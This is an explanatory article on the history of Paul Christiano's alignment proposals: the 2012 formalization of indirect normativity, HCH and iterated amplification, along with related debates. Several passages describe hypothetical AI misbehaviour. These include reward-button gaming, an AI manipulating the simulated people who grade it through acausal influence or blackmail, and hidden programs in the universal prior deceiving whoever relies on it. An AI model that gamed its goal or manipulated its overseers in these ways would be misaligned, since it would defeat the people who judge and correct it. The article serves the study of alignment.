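# Emulated humans as idealized overseers in Paul Christiano's alignment proposals

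## Before 2012: the difficulty of stating a goal, and the hope for uploads first

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what people want it to do. Two proposals by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano center on a human who exists only as a computation. In 2012 he suggested defining an AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would settle on after very long reflection. In 2016 he described HCH, in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy has the same help. In both proposals the simulated person is an idealized overseer whose judgment decides what the AI should do, but neither proposal requires anyone to run the simulation.

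Both ideas respond to the problem of how to give a goal to a machine much more capable than its makers. A small group of researchers had been arguing about this since the early 2000s, many of them in or around the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of these researchers hoped to gain time to solve the problem by first copying trusted humans into computers and leaving the hard thinking to the copies.

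### The trouble with writing a goal down

Researchers of the period usually pictured an AI's goal as a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes whose score the AI tries to maximize. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives two examples of how this can go wrong. An AI trained to make humans smile may acquire a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and fill the solar system with them. An AI whose goal is the pressing of a reward button may fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers for total reward. Neither machine has malfunctioned, and each is doing extremely well by its own measure. Modest goals are not obviously safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of an AI that has to make exactly ten paperclips, which readers of his work took up in the online discussion *Superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods*. Even that AI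 could end up covering the universe with computing equipment.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, turned the worry into a test for moral theories. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told. Given the principle "maximize pleasure", the genie would fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one experience. Given "minimize suffering", it would kill everyone painlessly. If told to satisfy human desires, it would find it easier to rewire people to desire only to lie on the ground than to build a utopia. Prohibitions do not help much, because the genie has reason to get round any that are outside its goal,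 and including them in the goal requires somebody to define "harm" and "human" exactly.

Muehlhauser and Helm attribute the danger to two properties, great power and literalness. A literal machine could understand its makers' intentions perfectly and still act on the rule they wrote, because it scores outcomes by that rule. The genie is only a thought experiment. Muehlhauser and Helm call their cases intuition pumps and concede that they cannot show that every moral theory would fail.

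A longer list of values looks like the natural repair. Yudkowsky's reply to that is the nearest thing in this early literature to a calculation. Write what people care about as a sum:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …

with a term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Someone who gives the AI ten commandments supplies, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms, V₁ to V₁₀. The copies will not quite match the originals. The bigger loss is everything from U₁₁ onwards (he runs the count to U₂₄₅ for illustration), which now has a weight of zero. If liberty is among the missing terms, a strong optimizer will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain on a term that made the list, and the result is an AI that keeps people from harm by taking away their freedom. Yudkowsky adds that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, so that the formalism itself brings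 in some error.

Muehlhauser and Helm use findings from psychology to cast doubt on whether careful people could simply write down all the terms. In one experiment, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to swap it for the rejected one. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they had never made. One man said "I like her smile", though he had chosen the photograph of a different, solemn-faced woman. Findings like this are good evidence that a list drawn from introspection will have errors that the people writing it cannot see, but not that the errors would be catastrophic. That part of the case assumes a single very powerful optimizer that nobody can correct afterwards.

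### Pointing to a process instead

Yudkowsky's own answer was to have the AI work out what people would want. In his example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and he extends the term well beyond cases of missing facts. If Fred decides to kill Steve and offers a principled reason, but the real cause is hatred and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, then Fred's volition does not include the killing. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to humanity as a whole. The AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, but only where the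 resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, and it would first be used to work out what people would want in its place.

The idea resembles older ones in moral philosophy. An entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, lists Rawls and Goodman's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together, and ideal advisor theories, which identify a person's good with what a better-informed version of that person would recommend. The same entry raises a problem for any scheme of long reflection, which is that some inputs change a person's mind without giving them a reason. If being convinced were all that mattered, a rotating pattern of pixels that "hacks" the brain would count as an argument, so the process needs a way to distinguish persuasion from damage. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour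 the approach, also leave open whose values to extrapolate, which procedure to use, whether the results would converge, and whether anyone could run the extrapolation without doing unacceptable harm.

The general strategy is called indirect normativity. Bostrom gave it a chapter in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though Christiano had already used the phrase in the title of his 2012 proposal. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with direct specification and defines it as saying what the AI should value by referring to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Bostrom wanted it because we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. He paired it with a principle of epistemic deference, under which humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true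 than ours.

Indirect normativity mostly shifts the difficulty of stating a goal. Designers no longer have to list the values, but they have to specify exactly which process the AI should consult, and calling a procedure "extrapolation" does not make it one. Yudkowsky jokes that he could apply the label to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. The approach lacked a precise way to refer to a particular human mind and to the conditions under which it thinks. People in the same circles already saw uploading as a candidate for specifying the mind, although most of them wanted it for a more practical purpose.

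### Uploads first

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means making a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The Oxford Martin School, announcing a workshop in May 2007, called it one-to-one modelling of brain function and thought it might be achieved by extrapolating existing technology. The standard reference was Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman took the roadmap's estimates to suggest that emulations might be feasible by the middle of this century.

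Emulations appeal to people worried about AI because an emulation of a decent person would already have that person's values, so nobody would have to write them down. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that emulations could also give researchers more time to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project reached emulation with a similar lead, and had the hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than a biological brain, the emulated researchers would have four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures. They would need those measures because Salamon did not regard a world of emulations as stable, since if human researchers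 can design AGI, emulated ones can design it sooner.

Speed also changes what kind of research is productive. To a mind running a thousand times faster, an ordinary computer seems a thousand times slower. In the conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon expected this to favour theoretical understanding over brute-force experiment, since thought would become abundant relative to computing power. Large numbers of fast emulations could also monitor the less humanlike AIs that came next.

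Shulman described how engineers could come to trust the emulations. They save the state of a willing person's emulation, then put copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly. Once satisfied, they can make any number of copies that start with the same motives. Because experience might change a copy's values, each copy agrees in advance to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh one from the saved state. The four-thousand-year figure doesn't reflect that going back to the saved state removes whatever the copy learned along with any drift in its loyalties, and a long research programme has to accumulate learning somewhere. Shulman allows for new snapshots after a period of study, but after long study an emulation is no longer quite the same mind that passed the tests.

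His paper is more a warning about where such methods lead than a plan. He argued that groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, which he called superorganisms, would be more productive than emulations that care about their own survival, and would outcompete them in an unregulated market. Identical loyal copies could staff a police force that upholds a liberal constitution or permanently keeps a tyranny in power. He concluded that people might do best to shape the character of the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation.

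Even so, emulation was the popular choice. Salamon reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would offer a safer route to AGI. A stronger version later circulated online, in which literally everyone at the workshops after the Summit wished that uploads could come first. The two accounts are compatible, but the poll is better evidence. It measured only a preference, and the plan ran into trouble over whether anyone could make uploads come first.

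The problem was that researchers must learn how a brain's parts work to emulate it, and they will understand some parts long before they can copy a whole brain. Those partial results could be enough for somebody to build an AI on the brain's principles that had neither a human upbringing nor human emotions. Salamon accepted the point. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and in her words "all three of these inputs also speed up brain-like AI". She said she was most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a later essay, again argues that nobody can get to whole emulations without producing partial ones that help AI developers.

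A two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit concluded, as its best guess, that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. Readers quoted and debated its report in the LessWrong thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?* The deciding consideration was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, which seemed worse. The participants were also pessimistic about the alternative, giving only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if AI designed from scratch came first. According to the report, the method used to gather these opinions had many shortcomings, so the figure is better evidence of the participants' mood than of the actual odds.

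One commenter in the thread doubted the premise, arguing that knowing how a neuron works helps about as much in building a brain-inspired AI as knowing how a transistor works helps in building an ordinary one. The reply was that evolution has already optimized neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Another exchange was about whether the extra four thousand years would help. One side argued that emulation speeds up everyone who has it, including people racing to build unsafe AI, so the extra time helps only if the careful group gets well ahead. The other side argued that someone who already dominates emulation has no strong reason to hurry on to AGI and can stop and think. The second argument seems right, but it assumes the lead that the plan was supposed to secure.

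### Running, defining and imitating

An alignment plan can involve an emulated person without anyone running an emulation. For example, it might involve Ana, a retired judge, and the question of how a town should share its water in a drought.

Under an uploads-first plan, engineers scan Ana's brain, then build and run an emulation of it. The emulation thinks about the drought, for a thousand subjective years if the hardware is fast enough, and then gives its answer. For the plan to work, the technology has to arrive before dangerous AI does, and the emulation has to stay sane and honest while it works.

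Alternatively, an engineer could give an AI the written goal of sharing the water as Ana's emulation would recommend after a thousand years of thought. Nobody runs the emulation, so the AI has to estimate its recommendation from what it knows about Ana, judges and droughts, much as a mathematician can have well-founded opinions about a number no one has computed. If the written description picks out Ana's emulation, it determines an answer, even if no one ever learns exactly what it is. Christiano's 2012 proposal works this way, with a far more careful description.

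Imitation learning doesn't require a brain scan. Engineers train a model on Ana's old judgments and letters to predict what she would write next. If they ask it about the drought, it produces roughly the ruling Ana would give this afternoon. The model copies her behaviour on the kinds of cases its training covered, though its internal process may be very different from hers, and on unfamiliar cases its answers may differ from hers without warning. It also doesn't provide the conclusions she would reach after a thousand years of thought. To get those from an imitator, someone would have to build the long reflection out of many short answers.

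## The 2012 proposal: a goal defined by a simulated person's long reflection

Christiano (2012) made his first proposal in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, posted on his blog Ordinary Ideas on 21 April 2012. The proposal describes a person mathematically, places that person in an imaginary environment with ample time and computing power, and uses their eventual conclusion to define the AI's goal. Christiano had a practical reason for leaving so much open. He thought it might be better to settle what is good before building such a machine, but that if catastrophe is close, it makes sense to concentrate on survival and leave the philosophy to the simulated person, who has more time.

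### From a person's records to a single number

The construction starts from data about a real person: a record of what reached their senses and what they did in response. Many computer programs would reproduce any such record. The definition favours the simplest, using the universal prior, which gives each program a weight of

2^(−L)

where L is the program's length in bits. If two programs both fit the record and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight. With enough data, the simplest program that fits should be a working model of the person, and should respond as they would to situations outside the record.

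Christiano thought the fragility of minds made a person easier to specify. A small mistake in the model would lead to bad predictions, and observations of the real person would quickly rule the model out. But observations can only rule out defects that show up in the record. A model of Ana, the retired judge, could match a month of her conversation perfectly and still go wrong in the third century of her reflection, when there are no observations to compare it with.

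Next, the definition places the model in a virtual environment with a terminal and a computer far more powerful than any real one. The simulated person can think for as long as they like, write software, run experiments and perhaps build enhanced minds or trustworthy AIs to help. When they finish, they enter their conclusion at the terminal.

What comes out is a number. The utility function here, unlike an ordinary one, takes no input at all. It is a piece of code that would print one value if somebody ran it for an extremely long time, and the AI tries to make that value high. This sounds impossible, since the output of a fixed program is a fixed mathematical fact. The AI can affect it because the simulated person may finish by writing a definition that mentions the AI. In a later description, Christiano imagined people who review everything the AI saw and did, then grade it from −1 to 1,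 with 0 for a world in which nothing morally relevant happens. In symbols,

U = G(A)

where G is the grading rule that the person settles on and A is the AI's conduct. The AI's decisions are part of the calculation, so the result depends on what it decides. Readers assumed an AI that runs updateless decision theory, which has an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure appears, including inside a calculation like this one.

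Scoring actions directly also avoids the need to define "outcome" in advance. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano compared scoring worlds, U(w), with scoring actions, U′(a). He left open whether scoring actions was good enough, because the goal of maximizing U(w) might be a useful principle for organizing a whole system.

Suppose an AI manages the water supply in Ana's town and has her number as its goal. It could drain a wetland to save this summer's crops. It can't compute what Ana would think about wetlands after a thousand years, but from reading her judgments, it estimates a 60% chance that she would grade the draining at 0.9 and a 40% chance that she would grade it at −0.8, so the expected grade is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.22. It could instead ration water, leave the wetland alone and ask people in the town what matters to them. It expects a grade of about 0.6 for that, whichever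 view Ana comes to hold, so it rations. The numbers are invented, but the proposal relies on this kind of reasoning. If people can form sensible expectations about what the process would output, an AI as clever as they are should be able to as well, perhaps by realizing that it can watch people or ask them.

Christiano did not think the proposal solved the problem of controlling AI, and he said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. But to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that he considered "not terrible", meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. Because the goal was precise, critics could now say exactly where it would fail.

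### Whether an AI could use the definition

One reader found the scheme too elaborate and compared it to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon for people to work on global warming. The reader thought living researchers should solve the problem themselves instead of leaving it to nonexistent uploads on nonexistent hardware. The reply was that the scheme doesn't need the uploads or the hardware, so a programmer could write the goal into a self-improving AI that starts on weak hardware.

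The AI might decide to run the simulation anyway. If a more accurate estimate of the number is valuable, the AI has a reason to turn everything within reach into computers to calculate it. The goal gives some protection, because almost anyone would give a very low grade to an AI that did this. But the AI has to realize that early, while its model of the person is still rough.

Another critic later argued from computational complexity that it may be infeasible to build an AI that pursues a goal like this. A learning system improves by making guesses and finding out how good they were. The simulation would take too much computation for anyone to run, so the system would get no feedback, and the simulation has no known structure that a smaller computation could exploit. The critic wanted to infer a utility function directly from human behaviour instead. Christiano agreed that no known technique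 could implement such an abstractly defined goal. He considered the approach a plan B at best, to be used if nothing with more direct feedback worked.

Christiano was not persuaded by the alternative either. Most real committees never reach an efficient compromise among their members, so an observer can't tell from a committee's decisions what that compromise would be. The observer has to predict how the members would go on deliberating, which brings back the long reflection. The critic thought a good inference procedure would recover the result of long deliberation without anyone having to specify the room in which it takes place, but neither side had a working method.

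### Whether the person would stay sane and wise

An early reader asked how anyone could know that the simulated person was intelligent enough. A village fool would fail, and even a reasonably intelligent adult might. The simulated person would have access to a vast computer, but it would help only if they could think of a good use for it.

More intelligence wouldn't prevent a person's values from drifting. Someone who spends centuries with a machine that can show them anything may end up with values they would have found repellent at the start. One critic suggested that the causes could include social pressures that turn harmful, imagined worlds that only seem wonderful, and unforeseen ways an ideal environment could warp people. The critic argued that if people outside the process can already describe how it might go wrong, they must be judging its result by some other standard, so the result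 can't be what "human values" means.

That argument seems right, but it need not defeat the 2012 proposal. Christiano needed only a goal good enough to pursue, not a correct analysis of value. He also said that the simulated person shouldn't try to spell out human values at all. They could instruct the AI to do whatever people want, or recommend that it ask people when the time comes. Ana might need a few years to write such an instruction carefully, and she could stop before the centuries in which she would be most likely to go wrong. The instruction would still have to be precise enough for the AI to follow, and like any other written goal, it could be taken too literally.

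### Influence from outside the room

Even though nobody is running the simulation, the AI could influence its outcome if the simulated person thinks about how the AI would behave. For example, Ana might run a copy of the AI in her virtual room to see how it responds to various grading rules. An AI that expected this might behave badly under every rule except one that makes high grades easy to get. Readers called this acausal control, meaning influence through someone's prediction of a decision instead of through a physical signal. The reader who raised it thought it a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

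A reply compared the situation to an AI box, in which a dangerous AI is kept in a sealed computer, except that here the people are inside and have to keep the AI out. The simulation should take no input, and its inhabitants should avoid running the outer AI, as they would any other unsafe program. A further comment pointed out that they can't exclude it forever, because a definition that grades the AI has to refer to it somehow, so they have to let it in once they understand enough. The discussion led to the conclusion that the AI should control what grade it gets but have no control over the people who write the grading rule. Nobody outside can enforce this, so the protection depends on the simulated person's judgment.

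Blackmail is a related danger. *An argument against indirect normativity* (2013) announced a new objection to Christiano's approach and reported that he had agreed it was serious. The post left out the details because its forum banned discussion of "basilisks", thought experiments in which a hypothetical mind threatens people who think about it. It said only that there was one obvious way to combine basilisks with Christiano's approach. Presumably, a simulated person with a vast computer could model a mind that makes threats, give in to it, and output the goal it demands.

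One reply held that blackmail was not a problem specific to indirect normativity. It could subvert any AI whose decision theory accounts for predictions and logical connections between agents, as well as more conventional AIs facing opponents who can credibly commit to a threat. Nobody yet knew how to describe an equilibrium in which blackmail doesn't benefit the blackmailer. Another participant thought the simulated researchers could protect themselves, since they could notice anything people notice today and could refuse to bargain until they understood bargaining. This participant considered the outer AI more likely to be the weak point, because it might lose a bargaining game and abandon the goal altogether.

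Those replies show that the problem is widespread, but that should do little to reassure someone choosing this design. If the person in the room gives in once, their mistake becomes the AI's goal. They also have unusual ways to get into trouble, because they have enough computing power to model almost any mind and can't call a colleague outside for help.

### Whether the simplest model is the person at all

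All these exchanges depend on the program in the room being a model of Ana. Four months before the proposal, Christiano (2011) explained in *Hazards for formal specifications* why it might not be. If the universe follows short deterministic laws, the most compact way to reproduce Ana's record may be to describe the whole universe, without identifying which part of it is Ana. Someone with far greater resources may also be simulating her. They could predict the experiment that collects her data and, if they controlled her surroundings, determine its results without her knowledge. Ana might also realize that others were trying to model her and change her behaviour to influence the model. Better measures of simplicity might remove individual hazards, but no general fix was known.

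The second hazard led to a long debate about whether the universal prior is "malign", meaning that some of the programs it weights heavily contain minds trying to mislead whoever relies on it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* uses a case very close to the 2012 proposal, in which people give a predictor sensor data and ask it what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year.

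Mark Xu (2020) set out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, whose title uses another name for the universal prior. The prior includes every possible program, and some programs simulate entire universes. A lawful universe can take very few bits to describe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, produces rich behaviour. Some simple universes will probably contain agents with preferences. If those agents work out that people elsewhere make decisions using the prior, they have a reason to influence its predictions.

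Such a roundabout program could be shorter than a straightforward model of Ana. The straightforward model has to encode our laws of physics and then the location of one woman's inputs and outputs, which fundamental physics doesn't single out. The rival encodes its own laws and a place where its inhabitants write their predictions, and they can choose a place that is easy to specify. If that makes the rival 30 bits shorter overall, it gets about a billion times the weight. The inhabitants would copy Ana's record faithfully until the reflection began, because any error would eliminate their program, and only then start to deviate. In an ordinary forecast, people would notice the deviation when the forecast failed, but nobody ever observes the reflection in the 2012 goal.

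In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that the universal prior is uncomputable, so no being inside one of its programs can, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone else using it. This makes it hard to see how such beings could search for universes where people rely on it. This is a good objection to careless versions of the argument, but it has less force against the 2012 proposal, which already assumes that an AI can reason usefully about a result it can't compute. If an AI can do that, the inhabitants of a simulated universe can too.

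Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the threat more seriously for a different reason. Prediction with the universal prior treats the predictor as outside the world, and gives no special weight to the fact that anything predicting our universe must be part of it. Wyeth thought this mistake might allow an attack, though he still had many reservations about whether the argument works. Nobody has shown that hostile programs would outweigh honest ones. But when an AI will pursue a goal without supervision, anyone who wants to rely on the prior has to show that it is safe, and they have no proof of that.

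Christiano later described the part of the proposal that modelled a person from recorded behaviour as mostly superseded, and said it had never really been necessary. He still valued the other half, which was to work out someone's values by seeing what they would do in a favourable environment. He called this "explicit" extrapolation.

### From a hypothetical person to future people

His later versions changed that half too. Looking back, Christiano was most concerned that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. To a lesser extent, he worried that people in circumstances very unlike the real world might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. He therefore based the goal on what actual people would conclude if an AI kept them safe while they thought. The disadvantage is that an AI operating among the people who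 will judge it can interfere with them.

One sketch deals with interference by multiplying scores. Every hour, a person looks at who they are about to become and says what fraction of their value they would lose by being replaced with that person. Much later, when they are wise enough to understand everything the AI did, they give a final score F between 0 and 1. The AI's utility is

U = F × (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × (1 − l₃) × …

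where each l is one hour's loss. If the AI kills the person and installs a robot accomplice, that hour's loss is 1 and the whole product is zero, however enthusiastic the accomplice is later. The formula is also very sensitive to small losses. At 0.001% an hour, about 92% of the value is left after a year, while at 0.1% an hour less than a fiftieth of one percent is left. Christiano expected many problems with this way of combining the scores, but thought the direction promising.

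Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed the idea in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report mostly about getting an AI to say honestly what it knows. In the appendix, they assume that this works, at least for straightforward questions, and ask how to build a utility function from the answers. A person today looks over the futures the AI is considering and picks the future person they would most like to hand their judgment to. The choice can rest on simple things, such as preferring a future self who has eaten to one who missed a meal. The AI predicts who that second person would choose, then who the third would choose, and so on for a long time. It picks its action according to how much the last person in the chain would like it.

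The AI needs to keep these people safe, acquire resources and influence on their behalf, and do what they ask once they know what they want. It can do this without predicting their opinions in any detail. An unaligned AI that seeks power must reason similarly about resources that its own future copies will use, so an equally capable aligned AI should be able to do so too.

Values can drift here too, through small errors in each choice of successor. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider this risk essentially unavoidable, because people already decide each day what kind of person to be tomorrow, with no guarantee that the sequence ends well. One answer to the worry that the last person might not be wise enough is that future people can build tools and change over many generations, and if they still can't solve the problem, there is little hope that anybody can. This answer is more convincing for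 a whole society than for one person alone in a virtual room.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to handle. In the appendix's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong to the viewer. The proposed remedy is to compare many futures that seemed equally good in advance, each with a different advertisement. In almost all of them the person doesn't care about paperclips, so the AI should discount the one in which they do. This method can fail when normal conditions are rare among the possibilities compared. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, averaging over possible atmospheres would count madness as the proper result of reflection. The AI would therefore also need a preference for conditions like those in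 which humans evolved.

Christiano acknowledged a further problem with using real people instead of a hypothetical one. Somebody far along the chain may realize that the AI made a bad decision long ago. If they report it, the AI will steer towards a different future, in which they never exist. They may therefore prefer to say that everything went well, and Christiano did not see a clear way to deal with that.

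## HCH from 2016: many short-lived copies instead of one long reflection

By 2014 Christiano was also working on an ideal that required less of the person. He described an AI, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Before each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this kind of agent approval-directed. Hugh only has to judge what Arthur does next, whereas the simulated person in the 2012 definition has to work out how to grade everything an AI ever does.

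Christiano also expected mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly and Hugh soon notices, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. In his Arbital post *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent maximizes how good its operator would consider an action "upon reflection". That phrase still needs a formal definition, as the 2012 goal did.

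Arthur only takes actions that look good to both him and Hugh, so even a brilliant Arthur makes ordinary decisions if Hugh is ordinary. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano proposed fixing this by letting Hugh consult Arthur while rating Arthur's actions. Hugh also oversees the Arthur he consults, and can ask Arthur for help with that too, and so on without end. HCH keeps this regress but replaces the actions with questions and answers.

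### A person who can consult themselves

Christiano published the definition on 29 January 2016 and reposted it in 2018 as *Humans Consulting HCH*. Hugh has a question-answering machine, and the machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy. In symbols,

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

where H(Q, M) is the answer the human gives to question Q with the help of machine M. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. Christiano thought it was the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment, meaning what they would conclude after thinking long and well enough, with all the help they need. He added that it had plenty of problems.

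Suppose Ana has an hour to decide how her town should share its water in the drought. An hour isn't enough, so she writes down ten narrower questions, such as how much water the reservoir will hold in September and what the town owes to the farms downstream. A fresh copy of Ana takes each question and splits it into ten more. If the splitting goes on to depth five, the number of Anas, including the one at the top, is

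1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

The copies work for an hour each, which adds up to a little over 55 working years of thinking, if a working year has 2,000 hours. Each copy's clock stops while she waits for answers, so none of them thinks for more than an hour. This avoids the centuries in a virtual room that might drive the person in the 2012 proposal mad or change their values, but it also means that no copy can study the drought for longer than her hour. The Ana at the top decides from ten short answers and doesn't have time to check the work beneath them.

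Perfect imitation is out of reach, so Christiano also described versions that someone could build. HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P, and its answer is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Predicting HCH itself would be a different and harder task for P, though it would generally give better predictions. Max-HCH outputs whatever a reinforcement learning algorithm finds when it tries to maximize the rating given by a human who can consult max-HCH. Neither system can be more capable than the algorithm it uses. Christiano guessed that max-HCH could probably match its algorithm's ability and that HCHᴾ probably couldn't. He also thought a more guarded human would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

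In the basic version, a copy answers one question and is gone, but in strong HCH, whoever consulted the copy can ask it follow-up questions. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a non-profit that studied such schemes, explains how this works. Ana keeps a pointer to the copy's state after each answer, and can return to any of those states or give the pointer to someone else. Pointers can also stand for data, so a copy can pass on a book or a list of a million items without reading it. With pointers, a large enough group of people can carry out any computation a computer can, since each person could perform one step of a simple universal machine. Much of HCH's apparent power comes from this, but it also means people could run a program none of them understands.

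### More than one answer to the definition

An equation that defines something in terms of itself can have many solutions. If Ana passes every question on unchanged, the machine's answer only has to equal itself, so any answer satisfies the definition. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called cousin_it described a worse case. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. That answer would also satisfy the definition.

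Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never ends, specifying the human doesn't pick out a single HCH. He said that if there is a bad solution, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one automatically. Another commenter suggested that the people inside HCH should answer whatever they can, split only the questions that are too complicated, and report failure when they are stuck. They could also pass down a count of how many times the question has been split. Ought's version gives each person a budget of consultations, and they pass on part of it with every subquestion. Someone with no budget has to answer alone. The person above can then use that answer, so the definition gives one result at every level.

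A budget stops the circularity, but it doesn't stop a copy near the bottom from writing something so persuasive that everyone above repeats it.

### Training towards HCH

Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for approximating HCH with a trained model. It alternates two steps. In amplification, a person answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of the current model. In distillation, a new model learns to give the same answers in one go. If Xₙ is the model after n rounds,

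Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify(H, Xₙ)

The first model learns what Ana can answer alone, and the second learns what she can answer with help from the first. If every ≈ were an exact equality, the sixth model would answer like the tree of 111,111 Anas, even though each round of training needs only one Ana at a time and her assistants. The trees get deeper with more rounds, and HCH is their limit.

Small errors can compound quickly. Suppose each subanswer is right 99% of the time, and Ana needs all ten to be right and can't spot a wrong one. Her answer is then right about 90% of the time. Someone one level higher who relies on ten answers like hers is right about 37% of the time. In practice, people would notice some errors and could ask the same question in several ways, but any method that relies on deep trees also has to make the answers more reliable.

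*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on five toy problems. In one, a rule sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and the model has to find where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications. Asking where k applications lead, then asking the same question from there, gives the answer for 2k applications. The other tasks were to find the shortest route through a network, trace a chain of variable assignments, find which tree in a forest a point belongs to, and add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern.

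A hand-written algorithm stood in for the human and split questions into smaller ones. To consult it less often, the researchers trained a second model to imitate its decisions. This took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with modestly more training steps than ordinary training and about twice the computation per question. The researchers concluded that training can be stable even though the model's target keeps changing and nobody supplies the correct answers. They also said that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

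In these experiments, Christiano and colleagues treated the splitting as a training aid, and noted that the trained model might solve the whole problem in a completely different way from the tree. So even if the model imitated HCH's answers perfectly, that would not make it think like a group of Anas.

### Whether short-lived copies can do deep work

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on these questions in 2018. Christiano had described to him people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, none of whom has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese. He doubted that such a bureaucracy could do difficult work, or that it would be safe if it could.

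Yudkowsky's test of what the copies could do was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about curvature. He chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use the method in an engineering design. If the copies began the day knowing arithmetic and were clever enough to understand algebra by evening, he could only imagine them inventing the method by operating, step by step, an artificial intelligence that they didn't understand.

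Christiano answered that people can distribute anything they can formalize. Intuition lets an expert quickly reach conclusions that would take a long time to reach formally, but a large group of people has time to work through the formal steps. When cousin_it asked what ten levels of people could achieve with ten questions and one day each, Christiano guessed they could go from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers. Such a tree would use over a billion person-days, or about three million years of work. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day in the tree would look like, but nobody in that discussion answered.

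Wei Dai, another critic of the scheme, pointed to skills that nobody can write down. After thirty years in court, Ana may be good at telling when a witness is lying. The skill is stored in the connections of her brain and may work only when she sees and hears the kind of thing she learned it from. If each copy of her reads one sentence of testimony, none of them can use it. Christiano accepted that amplification would lose abilities like this and have to rebuild them from scratch. He thought it mattered more whether a large enough number of people who had never learned the skill could find a good way to handle the same evidence. On this view, HCH has to preserve only enough of what made Ana a good judge for her copies to learn the rest.

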